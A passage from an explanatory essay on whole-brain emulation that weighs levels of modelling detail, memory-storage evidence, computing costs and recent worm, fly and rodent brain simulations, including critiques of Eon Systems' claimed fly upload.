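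People who want to copy a brain without understanding it therefore have a reason to move down the table to more detailed levels, until the computing becomes impossible. Byrnes's plan combines two levels. It would use learning algorithms described at level 1 and fill in their numerical values from a scan of individual synapses.

In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought emulation would need something between levels 4 and 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought parts of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first, but that a mature emulation could run mostly at levels 4 and 5. Starting with more detail is sensible, because the first modellers won't yet know what they can safely leave out. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum needed to capture what is specific to one person's brain, and that level 6 or finer was probably necessary to include everything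 that ion channels and proteins contribute.

The poll is weak evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom thank only thirteen participants, including Hanson and Koene, and people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are likely to think it feasible. The consensus was also imprecise, because a level 6 model needs ten million times as much computing as a level 4 model by the table's estimates.

### Scale separation

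Whether any of these levels is enough depends on scale separation, which makes it possible to predict a system's large-scale behaviour without tracking its smallest parts. Scale separation tends to occur when the small and large processes differ by orders of magnitude in size, energy or speed. In a laser, for example, enormous numbers of atoms interact with an oscillating field, but physicists need only a few large-scale quantities to predict how the beam grows and fades. A computer's logic is similarly separate from the electric currents in its circuits, so an emulator can work with ones and zeros alone. Turbulent water lacks scale separation because it contains swirls of every size, and the small ones affect the large ones.

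Sandberg and Bostrom's formula for emulation, in which a rule *f* gives the next state from the present state *x* and the input *I*, shows why the gap matters. Suppose that finer details *y*, which the model leaves out, also affect what happens next:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*), *y*(*t*))

Two brains could then have the same *x* and receive the same input, yet do different things, so no rule that uses only *x* could predict both correctly. Modellers could add *y* to the model, but if the brain were like turbulence, something even finer would affect *y*. They would have to continue down to the atoms, and no computer could run a model that detailed. Simulations of particular processes might still be useful, but none would reproduce the causes inside the whole brain.

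Modellers can ignore *y* if its effect is negligible or depends only on *x*, as the pressure of a gas depends on the average motion of its molecules. They can also ignore *y* if it amounts to random noise, which a computer can imitate. Engineers do something similar with turbulence. They simulate the air around an aeroplane using approximate formulas for the smallest swirls, and the results are good enough to design wings.

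Small causes can have large effects in a brain. In experiments, stimulating a single neuron has changed an animal's decision about what it sensed. This doesn't rule out a level 4 model, because such a model includes every neuron. But the model could fail if it left out a small detail that carries information. Byrnes's example is the molecular trace that a new taste leaves for several hours.

Some evidence suggests that a model can reproduce a neuron's spiking without simulating its ion channels. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, the classic description of how ion channels produce a spike, take about 1,200 operations to simulate a millisecond of one neuron's activity. Eugene Izhikevich devised a two-variable model that takes 13. By his own count, it can reproduce 21 features of how real neurons fire, compared with 19 for Hodgkin-Huxley and 3 for the basic integrate-and-fire model.

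Those figures are for a neuron without branches. In a real neuron, signals can interact within a dendrite, so one cell performs some of the computation of a small network. A model that treats the cell as a single point will miss this. Sandberg and Bostrom think the most likely places for a gap are at the synapse, where a simple rule might replace the detailed chemistry, and between single molecules and their concentrations. They are less hopeful that modellers could ignore single neurons and track only columns of cortex. They suggest looking for gaps by simplifying a very detailed model of a small piece of brain step by step until its behaviour noticeably changes.

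### Twenty million lobster circuits

The best-known evidence about how exactly a copy must match the original comes from the lobster's stomach. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order. They simplified the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses, and gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from nothing to overwhelming. They also prepared five versions of two of the neurons and six versions of the third, which differed in their ion channels. They then simulated every combination:

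5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 circuits

About 4 million of these, or 20%, fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test, comparing 15 features of each rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the full set, all 15 features were within the normal range.

The successful circuits had little else in common. All 150 combinations of neuron versions could produce the rhythm, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength in the range. The seventh nearly always had to be weak. In one pair of circuits with almost identical rhythms, every setting that Prinz and colleagues compared differed at least threefold. A more recent modelling study, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, also found circuits with similar rhythms and very different settings. Seven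 of its 15 parameters varied over more than 94% of their allowed range.

This is encouraging for brain emulation. If hundreds of thousands of settings work, a copy may not need an exact value for every synapse, and some measurement errors will be harmless. Real lobsters also seem to work with a range of settings, since measurements of the same neuron in different animals show severalfold differences in its ion channels.

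Critics can cite the same result, because it means a model can match a circuit's activity perfectly and still have the wrong settings, and the mistake may show only when conditions change. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* points out that disturbing two apparently identical circuits, for instance by injecting current, can reveal how they differ. According to *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, a neural system can withstand some changes to its settings and be highly sensitive to others. A copied brain might therefore pass every test at normal temperature but malfunction when its simulated body develops a fever.

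Almost 98% of the circuits failed the strict test, so the tolerance is also narrower than it first appears. A setting that works in one circuit may fail in another, because it has to suit the circuit's other settings. For example, a rhythm might need either a strong first synapse and a weak second one, or the reverse. If modellers average measurements from animals of both kinds, they will get two medium synapses and perhaps no rhythm. This is a problem for Schons's expectation that the first emulations will pool data from many animals.

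Prinz and colleagues also found that circuits with the same synapses could produce completely different activity if their neurons had different ion channels, which is a bigger problem for anyone relying on a wiring diagram. In some of these circuits, one neuron fired continuously while the others were silent. The title of a later study of the same circuit states its main finding: *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*. If that is true more widely, modellers can tolerate some mistakes about synapses but need good information about each cell's own electrical properties, which electron microscope images mostly don't provide.

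A model of three neurons is limited evidence about a whole brain. *Models Wagging the Dog* questions whether real circuits have such varied settings, and whether a database of models is a suitable way to find out. Prinz and colleagues acknowledge that a real circuit also has to work when neuromodulators change its behaviour, which might rule out many of the settings that passed their test. That would help modellers, because each extra requirement leaves fewer possible settings.

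### Where the brain keeps its memories

A generic emulation could perhaps use any settings that work, but an emulation of a particular person needs that person's memories. The level of description it needs therefore depends partly on how the brain stores memories. In *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) describe storage in synapses as the dominant view, supported by the vast majority of studies, but say that conclusive evidence is still missing.

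In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists. Thirty-three had published on the physical basis of memory, and the rest had attended a conference on computational neuroscience. Of those who answered, 70.5% agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of changes in which neurons connect and how strongly, rather than of molecular details within cells.

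They agreed much less about what a scan would have to show. The survey offered a range of scales and asked which features a scan would have to measure to read a memory from a motionless brain. Most respondents thought it would have to measure structures about 500 nanometres across, but not the atomic details of molecules. They did not agree on a scale between those two, although a majority thought the scan would have to measure the types and positions of at least some individual molecules.

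That can be consistent with the 70.5%, because a memory may depend only on the strength of synapses, even if finding that strength may take a molecular measurement. Many synapses are "silent" because they lack a certain type of receptor, and Sandberg and Bostrom note that these look the same as working synapses in an electron microscope. So a model might run at level 4, with a few numbers for each synapse, while the scan that supplied those numbers had to detect proteins. Arguments about the right level often confuse the detail the model needs with the detail the scan must capture.

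The survey also asked for probabilities, on the assumption that technicians had preserved an animal's brain perfectly with chemicals and cold:

| What might be possible in theory | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Decoding at least some long-term memories from the preserved brain | 41% |
| An emulation with the animal's memories, using recordings from other animals of its species | 40% |
| The same emulation, using recordings from the animal itself | 62% |

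The answers behind the first median clustered around 10% and 75%. The memory specialists gave a lower median than the others, 30% against 50%, but there were so few of them that the difference could be due to chance. The rise from 40% to 62% suggests that many neuroscientists don't expect structure alone to show how an individual's cells behave. The median respondent gave even odds of an emulated worm by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125.

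Only 12% of the specialists and 7% of the others replied, and people who find such questions silly may have given up partway. One of the three authors works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in the answer, since biostasis means preserving people in the hope of reviving them. The invitation described the survey only as being about the neuroscience of memory. Biostasis practitioners are somewhat more confident. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, put the same statement about connections to 22 of them, and 81% of those who chose a standard answer agreed.

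An experiment on mice shows why an emulation may need more than a map of connections. According to the US National Institute of Mental Health's *Study illuminates the structural features of memory formation*, researchers trained mice on a conditioning task and permanently labelled neurons in the hippocampus that were active as they learned. About a week later, they reconstructed the tissue with an electron microscope. The study's abstract, which Carboncopies (2025) reproduces, reports that the labelled neurons had no strong preference for connecting to one another, contrary to what the common summary of learning, "cells that fire together wire together", might suggest. The labelled neurons had instead gained more contact points that each serve several synapses, and some of their synapses had grown. Their mitochondria and their contacts with astrocytes had also changed.

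All of these changes are visible in an electron microscope, which is encouraging for brain scanning. But software that recorded only which neurons connect to which would discard most of them. The study covers one brain region at one point in time, and some of the changes may support a memory without storing any of it.

The effects of cold make it even harder to tell which level of description an emulation needs. Many synapses are on dendritic spines, tiny bumps along a neuron's branches. When experimenters chill neurons from the hippocampus, the spines disappear, then return in the same places when the cells warm up. Patients keep their long-term memories after surgeons cool them deeply and stop their circulation. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues suggest that these findings could cast doubt on the idea that memories depend only on where the spines are. If the patients' spines also disappear,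 something else must retain the information while they are gone.

### How long the emulation has to run

Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation" by the minimum requirements for a model to count as an emulation rather than a simulation, though a model that meets them may still be inaccurate. They rate models on seven scales: the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons included, the variety of cell types, how far connections can change, the detail of each neuron, neuromodulation, and resolution in time. A model at the demanding end of these scales has a complete and verified connectome, neurons divided into compartments, several interacting neuromodulator systems, and connections that can grow and disappear. This corresponds roughly to level 5 of the eleven levels, with some of level 6.

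Critics such as Byrnes also want an emulation to include slow changes inside cells, such as shifts in which genes are active, but none of the seven scales measures these directly. The time scale measures only how finely a model resolves time, from not at all to microseconds, so a model could score well on it without any record of what the animal ate five hours earlier. Zanichelli and colleagues have a separate scale for how long a model can keep learning, from seconds to years, and a model without the slow chemistry might score badly on that one. They deliberately say little about genes and proteins, and they treat which details are necessary as a question that only experiments can settle.

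Part of this disagreement is about how long the emulation has to work. Spikes and synapses may be enough for a reaction that takes less than a second. Over tens of milliseconds to minutes, repeated firing temporarily strengthens or weakens many synapses, which modellers can represent with one to three extra numbers per synapse. Over hours, gene activity and other slow chemistry begin to matter. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation could probably omit the growth of new neurons if it only had to run for a few days, but that it would be severely confused if its synapses never changed. The cellular changes over hours that critics want included are therefore necessary for long-term use, though not for a short demonstration.

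### The cost of finer detail

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model mouse neuron needs between 0.3 and 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The range covers neurons that are single points and neurons with five compartments. Multiplying by the number of neurons gives the cost of a whole brain. Their mouse totals imply about 70 million neurons, and a human brain has about 86 billion:

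| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second, low estimate | 0.3 × 10⁶ × 7 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10¹³ | 0.3 × 10⁶ × 8.6 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Operations per second, high estimate | 4 × 10⁶ × 7 × 10⁷ ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10⁶ × 8.6 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Memory | 1 to 2 terabytes | 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes |

The human column is based on the assumption that a human neuron takes no more computing power to run than a mouse neuron. Scaling by synapses instead makes little difference. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a mouse has 0.1% as many synapses as a human, so a human brain would need 1,000 times the computing power of a mouse brain, rather than about 1,200 times.

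One advanced AI chip can do the arithmetic for a mouse brain, but it has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so storing the emulation would take four to eight chips. A human brain would need about 4,500 to 9,000, which is well within the size of today's large AI data centres. The estimate leaves out the traffic between chips, however. Every spike has to reach thousands of other neurons, many of them on other chips, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider memory and the connections between chips the main hardware limits.

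Finer detail requires far more computation. Sandberg and Bostrom's level 5 divides each neuron into about 10,000 compartments instead of five, and needs 10²² operations per second. A computer with just enough power to run the more demanding human model in the table would take about eight hours to simulate one second at level 5, eleven months at level 6, and about nine years at level 7.

These figures probably overstate the computation needed for the chemistry, because they are based on updating every concentration 10,000 times a second, although many concentrations change slowly. If once a second were enough, level 6 would need about 10²¹ operations per second, and the same computer would take about 50 minutes to simulate one second. Some of the chemistry at synapses is much faster, so the true requirement would be somewhere in between.

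We can make a similar estimate for the slow changes that Byrnes wants to include. If the model stores one byte for the activity of each of a neuron's 20,000 or so genes, it needs another 20 kilobytes per neuron, which roughly doubles the memory. Updating each gene once a minute, with 1,000 operations per update, adds about 0.3 million operations per second for each neuron, the same as the neuron model that needs the least computation. Simulating this slow chemistry would therefore take little computing power, but it would be hard to measure the chemistry and find the rules it follows. The simulation would need much more computing power if it had to track proteins separately at each of a neuron's thousands of synapses.

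Other additions vary widely in the memory and computing they need. If glia process information in detail, including them would increase the memory needed at least tenfold, but would add less to the computing because their signals take seconds. Modeling the electric fields between neurons would need only about ten terabytes for a whole human brain.

The level also determines when emulation might become affordable. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom calculated when a million dollars would buy enough processing to emulate a human brain in real time. The trend in supercomputers gave 2019 for level 4 and 2044 for level 6, while the trend in ordinary computers gave 2042 and 2087. The 2019 date was too optimistic, since no million-dollar machine that year came near the 10¹⁸ operations per second estimated for level 4.

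### Functional copies

A functional copy, such as the simulated mouse that a commenter on Byrnes's essay proposed, would avoid most of this expense. Its makers would train a neural network instead of modelling the brain's parts, so it belongs near the top of the table, but they wouldn't need the understanding that a level 1 model normally requires. Supporters argue that behaviour and brain activity carry traces of whatever produced them, so a network that learns to predict enough of either will recover some of the brain's structure.

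Wang, Fahey and colleagues did this for part of the mouse's visual cortex in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025). They showed films to mice running on a treadmill and recorded their neurons' activity with calcium imaging. They then trained a network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice and about 66,000 neurons. Most of the network is a shared core that processes the film. For each neuron, a small additional part selects a position in the image and combines 512 features from the core to predict the neuron's activity. The network also uses the mouse's gaze direction, running speed and pupil size.

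To measure accuracy, they divided the correlation between predicted and recorded activity by the highest correlation that a perfect model could reach, given how much a neuron's responses vary by chance:

CCnorm = CC / CCmax

When fitted to new mice with less than half an hour of recordings from each, the shared core scored above 0.65 on new films, where a perfect model would score 1. Networks trained from scratch on a single mouse needed over an hour of recordings.

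The network also predicted responses to moving patterns, flashing dots and visual noise, although it had trained only on natural films. For the neurons most sensitive to the angle of a line, its estimate of the preferred angle was typically within 4 degrees of the measured one. This is a good answer to the worry that a functional copy fails on any new input. But the test conditions were only partly new, because the mice were still running in place and watching a screen.

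Some evidence also supports the claim about recovering structure. Wang and colleagues used the 512 numbers that describe a neuron's responses to identify its type, and were right 32% of the time, compared with 9% for random guessing among the 11 types. Related studies used the same numbers to help predict which neurons connect. The network was trained without anatomical data, so this information must have come from neural activity alone. But a method that misidentifies about two neurons in three is still far from producing a wiring diagram.

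The network is a simulation, not an emulation. Its model neurons don't send signals to one another, so researchers can't cut a connection and see what happens, as they could in a working emulation. The recordings captured about six or seven images a second, which is too slow to distinguish individual spikes. Wang and colleagues say their model covers only parts of the visual system, in mice that were passively watching. It has no memories or goals, and it is based mostly on data from the eight original mice, not from the individual it imitates.

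Copying an individual this way would require far more data about that person. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a diary. Someone who writes 1,000 words a day for 60 years produces about 130 megabytes of text. If a brain's 10¹⁵ synapses store one bit each, which some theoretical models suggest is about right, they hold around 125 terabytes, a million times as much. A huge number of different brains could therefore have produced the same diary.

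Comparing the totals may exaggerate the gap, because people might not be able to recall most of what their synapses store. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory experiments that people learn about two bits a second while awake and retain around 10⁹ bits over a lifetime. That is about 125 megabytes, almost exactly the size of the diary. A long enough diary could in principle hold as much as its writer remembered, but real diaries hold less because people repeat themselves and leave out most of what they know, including skills such as riding a bicycle.

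Recordings from inside the brain would narrow the possibilities much faster, especially if experimenters also disturbed the neurons and watched how they responded. But even in mice, researchers can record only a little over 1% of the brain's neurons at once. In people, they can record only from very small areas, and only in hospitals. For now, anyone making a functional copy of a particular person would have to rely mostly on what that person had said and written.

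## What simulations of worm, fly and rodent brains have shown

Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for a few small animals, so they can already test the idea of copying a brain. If a model built from such a diagram behaves like the animal, and does so because of the diagram, that is evidence for the approach. A failure may show what the diagram leaves out.

### A worm with 302 neurons

*C. elegans* should be the easiest case, because it has only 302 neurons and researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models joining its nervous system to a simulated body now reproduce particular behaviours. One of these, BAAIWorm (2024), moves towards food along a zigzag path like a real worm's. But when the group rated models of several animals on ten scales, no model scored highly on all of them.

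In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt published by Scientific American, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung gives some reasons for the slow progress. Most of the worm's neurons don't fire spikes, so the usual simple models don't fit them, and they are harder to record from than mouse neurons. The original diagram also didn't show which synapses were excitatory and which inhibitory. The 302 neurons fall into about 100 types, so nearly every neuron may need its own model, shared only with its twin on the other side of the body.

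Seung expects the human brain to be easier in this respect because it has far fewer types of neuron than neurons, so the wiring should account for much more of what the brain does. That is a fair reason to be cautious about generalizing from the worm. But Seung also assumes that neurons of one type behave alike in all normal brains, and the lobster measurements showed severalfold differences between animals in the ion channels of the same neuron.

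Randi and colleagues (2023) measured how closely the worm's signals follow its wiring. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The responses differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring. One reason is that neurons release chemicals called neuropeptides, which can reach cells the neurons aren't connected to, sometimes in less than a second. This counts against Davidad's argument that quick thinking depends only on membranes and synapses, although chemicals don't have far to travel in a worm.

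These measurements count against copying a brain from its wiring diagram alone. They are less of a problem for copying in general, because Randi and colleagues didn't need to know what a neuron was for to measure its effect on the others. Their measurements also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. But the method is impractical for human brains, because activating 86 billion neurons one at a time, for one second each, would take about 2,700 years.

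### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

In 2005 IBM and Henry Markram's institution in Lausanne began the Blue Brain Project, which aimed to simulate rodent cortex in great detail and eventually a whole brain. In a 2009 lecture Markram promised a simulated human brain within ten years.

Markram's laboratory measured the electrical behaviour of many types of neuron and modelled each type as hundreds of compartments. Seung credits Markram for the realism of these neurons. But nobody had a wiring diagram, or connectome, of the cortex, so Markram's project, Blue Brain, had to guess the connections. It assumed that a synapse forms with some probability wherever an axon touches a dendrite. Researchers had already found exceptions to this rule, and Seung expected many more. The worm's modellers did have a connectome, but they lacked good models of the neurons.

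Seung's more serious complaint was that Blue Brain had no clear test of success. When Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced a simulation of a cat's brain in 2009, Markram called it a scam because its neurons were too simple. Seung thought this cast doubt on Markram's work too, since anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and claim that the result is like a brain.

In 2015 the project published a model of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses, representing about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex. Its activity reproduced a range of laboratory results that the modellers had not tuned it to match. This is decent evidence that the model is accurate for a small circuit, but it has no senses or body, so it can't be used to test whether a simulated brain would behave like a rat's.

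Markram helped to start the Human Brain Project in 2013 to extend this work to the human brain. After the criticism from other scientists, the project moved towards brain atlases and shared computing tools, and it ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain. Markram's forecast was badly wrong. But neither project tested copying in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, because neither had a scanned brain to copy. The supercomputer simulations on a nearly human scale that Zanichelli and colleagues mention did not test it either, because they are tests of the hardware. Wang and colleagues' network for the mouse's visual cortex learned from recordings rather than from a scanned brain, so it was not a test of copying either.

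### A fly brain with one fitted number

Philip Shiu and colleagues ran a much more direct test in 2024, using FlyWire's map of a female fly's brain. They treated every neuron as an identical integrate-and-fire unit. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, reuse the model and give its details. The input to each neuron, *g*, raises or lowers the voltage and then fades:

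τs · d*g*/d*t* = −*g*

Here τs is 5 milliseconds. The voltage rests at −52 millivolts, and the neuron fires at −45. Whenever a neuron fires, it changes *g* in each neuron it connects to by

Δ*g* = *s* · *n* · 0.275 millivolts

where *n* is the number of synapses between the two. The sign *s* is positive for an excitatory neuron and negative for an inhibitory one, and software predicts which it is from the microscope images. With these values, a resting neuron fires only if about 160 excitatory synapses deliver their input at the same moment.

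Shiu and colleagues took most of the constants from earlier work and fitted only the 0.275, so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons would trigger a motor neuron for the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The model still worked when this number was changed by 30%. They then used the model to predict which other neurons take part in feeding and grooming, and experiments on live flies confirmed most of the predictions.

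The announcement of a later project, which Human Progress reposted, put the 2024 model's accuracy at predicting "motor behavior" at 95%, and Futurism repeated the figure. But the model had no body, so it couldn't move. The researchers activated some of its neurons, saw which others fired, and checked whether the same neurons in real flies responded to tastes or were necessary for feeding. A percentage based on such checks is the share of predictions about neurons that were correct in a few well-studied circuits, not the share of a fly's behavior that the model reproduces.

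Even so, this is probably the best evidence for copying a brain from its structure, because the modellers fitted so little. It may not carry over to mammals. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains that fly brains vary little between individuals and that their wiring drives much of what flies do, whereas more depends on learning in the mammalian cortex.

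### Eon's "upload"

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean itself and eats, with a display of flickering neurons beside it. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, posted that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) then explained that the team had joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body. The two run in a loop:

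1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the corresponding sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates the next 15 milliseconds of activity.
3. Software reads a handful of neurons that carry commands out of the brain and turns their activity into simple instructions, such as how fast to walk.
4. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what it senses.

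The brain model had a smaller part in the behaviour than the video suggests.

| Behaviour | What the brain model did | What did the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | A neuron called oDN1 set the forward speed | A ready-made controller, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs |
| Steering | Neurons called DNa01 and DNa02 fired | Eon's team chose how their firing affected the turn, and the controller carried it out |
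| Grooming | Virtual dust activated touch neurons in the antennae, which activated command neurons | A controller moved the forelegs |
| Feeding | Taste neurons activated a motor neuron for the proboscis | The body model made the feeding movement |

A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, and thousands more in its nerve cord that turn those commands into leg movements. Eon's model leaves out the nerve cord. It includes a published model of the visual system, but Eon describes the visual model's activity as somewhat "decorative" because it barely affects what the simulated fly does.

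Eon compares the command neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let us predict the car's movements without simulating the engine. That is a reasonable way to simplify a model, but the simulated fly's smooth movement is no evidence about the brain model, just as a car's smooth ride is no evidence about its driver. A short script that made the simulated fly groom when dust built up and feed when it touched sugar could have produced a similar video.

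The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, makes much the same objection in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. A body model with built-in balance and a fixed gait can turn badly timed or even random signals into steps. The virtual world was also so simple that there may have been only one right thing to do at each moment. The neurons lighting up in the video belonged to the visual model, which does not describe any particular fly's brain.

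Eon acknowledges that its simulated fly has no hunger, hormones or learning, and that the links between brain and body are "somewhat arbitrarily chosen by hand". It adds that the 15-millisecond step may be too slow for some behaviours, and that nobody should take the result as proof that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does. These caveats don't fit well with Andregg's claim to have uploaded a fly.

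In his defence, Andregg told The Verge that uploading comes in different levels. Sandberg and Bostrom also rank success by levels, so the principle is sound. But a level needs requirements, and Eon's fly doesn't meet the published ones. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, co-wrote Zanichelli and colleagues' report. Shiu's brain model has no compartments, neuromodulators or changing connections, so it doesn't meet that report's minimum for an emulation. If using a real wiring diagram is enough for a partial upload, the 2024 model was already one before Eon gave it a body.

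Shiu is more cautious than Andregg. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, he agrees that the fly is "not a full blown copy" and suggests calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington showed that realistic walking proves little. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), they made a simulated fly walk using the wiring of a worm.

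Brunton and colleagues modelled the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* with connection strengths based on synapse counts, much as Shiu had done for the fly, except that most of the worm's neurons respond in a graded way instead of spiking. The fly had 148 sensors that measured the angles of its legs and body and how those angles were changing. They mixed these signals at random and fed them into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether a neuron normally detects touch, smell or something else. An artificial neural network then converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points in the fly's legs.

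They trained only this last network, using deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and increasingly repeats those that earn a higher score. The score depended on how closely the legs followed the recorded movements of real flies. The resulting walking was highly realistic, even though worms have no legs and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total.

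We can write the whole arrangement as

*a* = *D*(*B*(*s*))

where *s* is what the body senses, *B* is the brain model, *D* is the trained network and *a* is the resulting movement. Training changes *D* until *a* looks right. If *B* preserves enough information about *s*, there will usually be some *D* that works, whatever the wiring inside *B*. So when *D* is flexible and someone has trained it on the behaviour in question, correct behaviour can't confirm that *B* is a good model of a brain.

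Brunton and colleagues concluded that the model was scientifically meaningless. They also wrote that a randomly connected network could have worked as well as the worm's, but they didn't test one. The first of the three reviewers whose comments appear with the paper asked for this control, along with a shuffled version of the worm's wiring and a simpler system in its place. The reviewer also noted that copying a short stretch of walking may be an easy task, and that Eon had published so little about its methods that Brunton's team had no well-defined target to refute.

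The other two reviewers doubted that the model was so meaningless. Worms wriggle rhythmically and walking is also rhythmic, so training might have adapted a real rhythm in the worm's circuits to control legs. If so, a model with worm wiring might do much worse at navigating by sight. The third reviewer also asked how Brunton and colleagues would have recognised a useless model if they hadn't already known that the brain came from the wrong animal.

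That is the hardest of these questions, and the paper doesn't answer it. Even if the worm's wiring did supply a useful rhythm, realistic walking wouldn't show that a fly's body had a fly's brain. The missing control matters for a different claim, that the worm's wiring contributed nothing.

The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to connect the parts of its simulated fly, whereas Eon writes that it set the links between brain and body by hand and used body controllers trained by imitation learning. In both accounts, trained software produced the leg movements. Srinivas Turaga, who models fly brains at Janelia, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly.

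### Flies playing video games

The male fly map of September 2026 includes the nerve cord, so Eon can no longer cite the lack of a mapped cord as one of its excuses. In principle, researchers can now use a model to trace a signal from the eyes or antennae through the brain to the motor neurons of the legs. Januszewski and Jain also point out that researchers can compare the male map with the female ones to see how much wiring varies between individuals.

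Within days, hobbyists had connected the data to video games. According to Gizmodo, one developer used each frame of the shooting game *Doom* to stimulate sensory neurons and converted the resulting activity into game controls. Whenever the player took damage, the program stimulated two dopamine cells, a kind of punishment meant to teach the fly. In another developer's version of *Super Mario 64*, Mario jumped and kept bumping into walls.

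Mineault looked for the code behind these projects and found that most of those with public code don't demonstrate a full loop from sensation to movement. The developer of a fly that plays the rhythm game *Beat Saber* said that it had been overtrained on one song and couldn't play others. The fly had more or less memorised a sequence of moves and made little use of what it saw. Other developers trained a flexible program on top of the connectome or adjusted the strengths of its connections, which Mineault thought left the connectome "beside the point". He still enjoyed the demonstrations and thought they might lead to some real science.

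### Running the wiring without training

Minnick and colleagues came closer to a real test in October 2026. They used a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, with 172,433 cells, and kept every constant in Shiu's model at its published value. The total includes 6,281 glia and 83 pieces of air tube, which they simulated as neurons, but these had almost no connections. They did no training and connected the network to NeuroMechFly with two fixed rules.

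Before giving the network a body, the researchers tested 15 pathways with known effects, and wrote down in advance what would count as success. Seven passed, including the one by which sugar makes a fly extend its proboscis. In general, a pathway worked if it supplied at least about 2% of the input to its target neuron.

The model's failures are at least as useful as its successes. A neuron called the giant fibre triggers a fly's emergency take-off, but in the model it couldn't activate the motor neuron for the jump. In a real fly, electrical junctions also connect these two cells, but the map shows only chemical synapses. When the researchers added a connection by hand to replace the missing junctions, the pathway worked.

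In the model, the steering neurons DNa01 and DNa02 turned the body the wrong way. In a real fly, DNa02 turns the animal towards the neuron's own side by reducing the activity that drives the legs on that side. The model has no spontaneous activity to reduce, so DNa02 increased the drive instead. Adding background activity corrected DNa01 on both sides and DNa02 on one. Eon's fly avoided this problem because its makers chose how these neurons would affect turning.

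Minnick and colleagues then tested 20 simulated flies in nine arenas with 32 sources of odour behind walls. As a control, they rewired the network at random but kept each neuron's number of connections and its type (excitatory or inhibitory).

| Version of the fly | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Random rewiring | 18% |
| Mushroom body (a region for smell and learning) removed | 11% |
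| Random walk at the fly's speed | 7% |
| Earlier leg commands replayed from a new starting angle, with the senses off | 2% |

These results support copying from structure less strongly than they appear to, because one of the hand-written rules chooses the direction of the turn by comparing the odour on the left and right. The connectome supplies a single number that sets how strongly the fly is attracted to the smell, which was 1.41 with the measured wiring and 0.11 after rewiring. In a simpler arena with three sources, the researchers fixed this number at 1.44 in flies without a mushroom body, and these flies again reached every source. A constant could therefore replace the whole region for this task. The experiment shows that the measured wiring carries a signal from the nose to the correct output neurons and that random wiring mostly loses it. As Minnick and colleagues acknowledge, it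 doesn't show that the connectome computes which way to turn.

Activity inside the network was also far from normal. An odour activates 5 to 10% of the mushroom body's main cells in a real fly, but it activated 68% of them in the model, and most kept firing after the odour had gone. As a result, when the researchers added a learning rule based on dopamine, the simulated flies learned to avoid a smell even if the punishment came without it. They learned properly only after the researchers reduced one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength. Attempts to teach a connectome to play *Doom* using dopamine cells may well have the same problem.

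### Rhythm and coordination

Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, partly answer the question of whether a rhythm is good evidence. They simulated the leg circuits in the nerve cords of two male flies and compared them with rewired versions. They used the same search to set three overall values for each network and trained none of the connections.

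Many of the rewired networks produced a stronger rhythm than the real ones. Walking also requires the muscles that bend and straighten a joint to take turns, so Guan and colleagues measured this with a score based on the correlation ρ between the activity *e* of the neurons that straighten a joint and the activity *f* of those that bend it:

*S* = average of −ρ(*e*, *f*)

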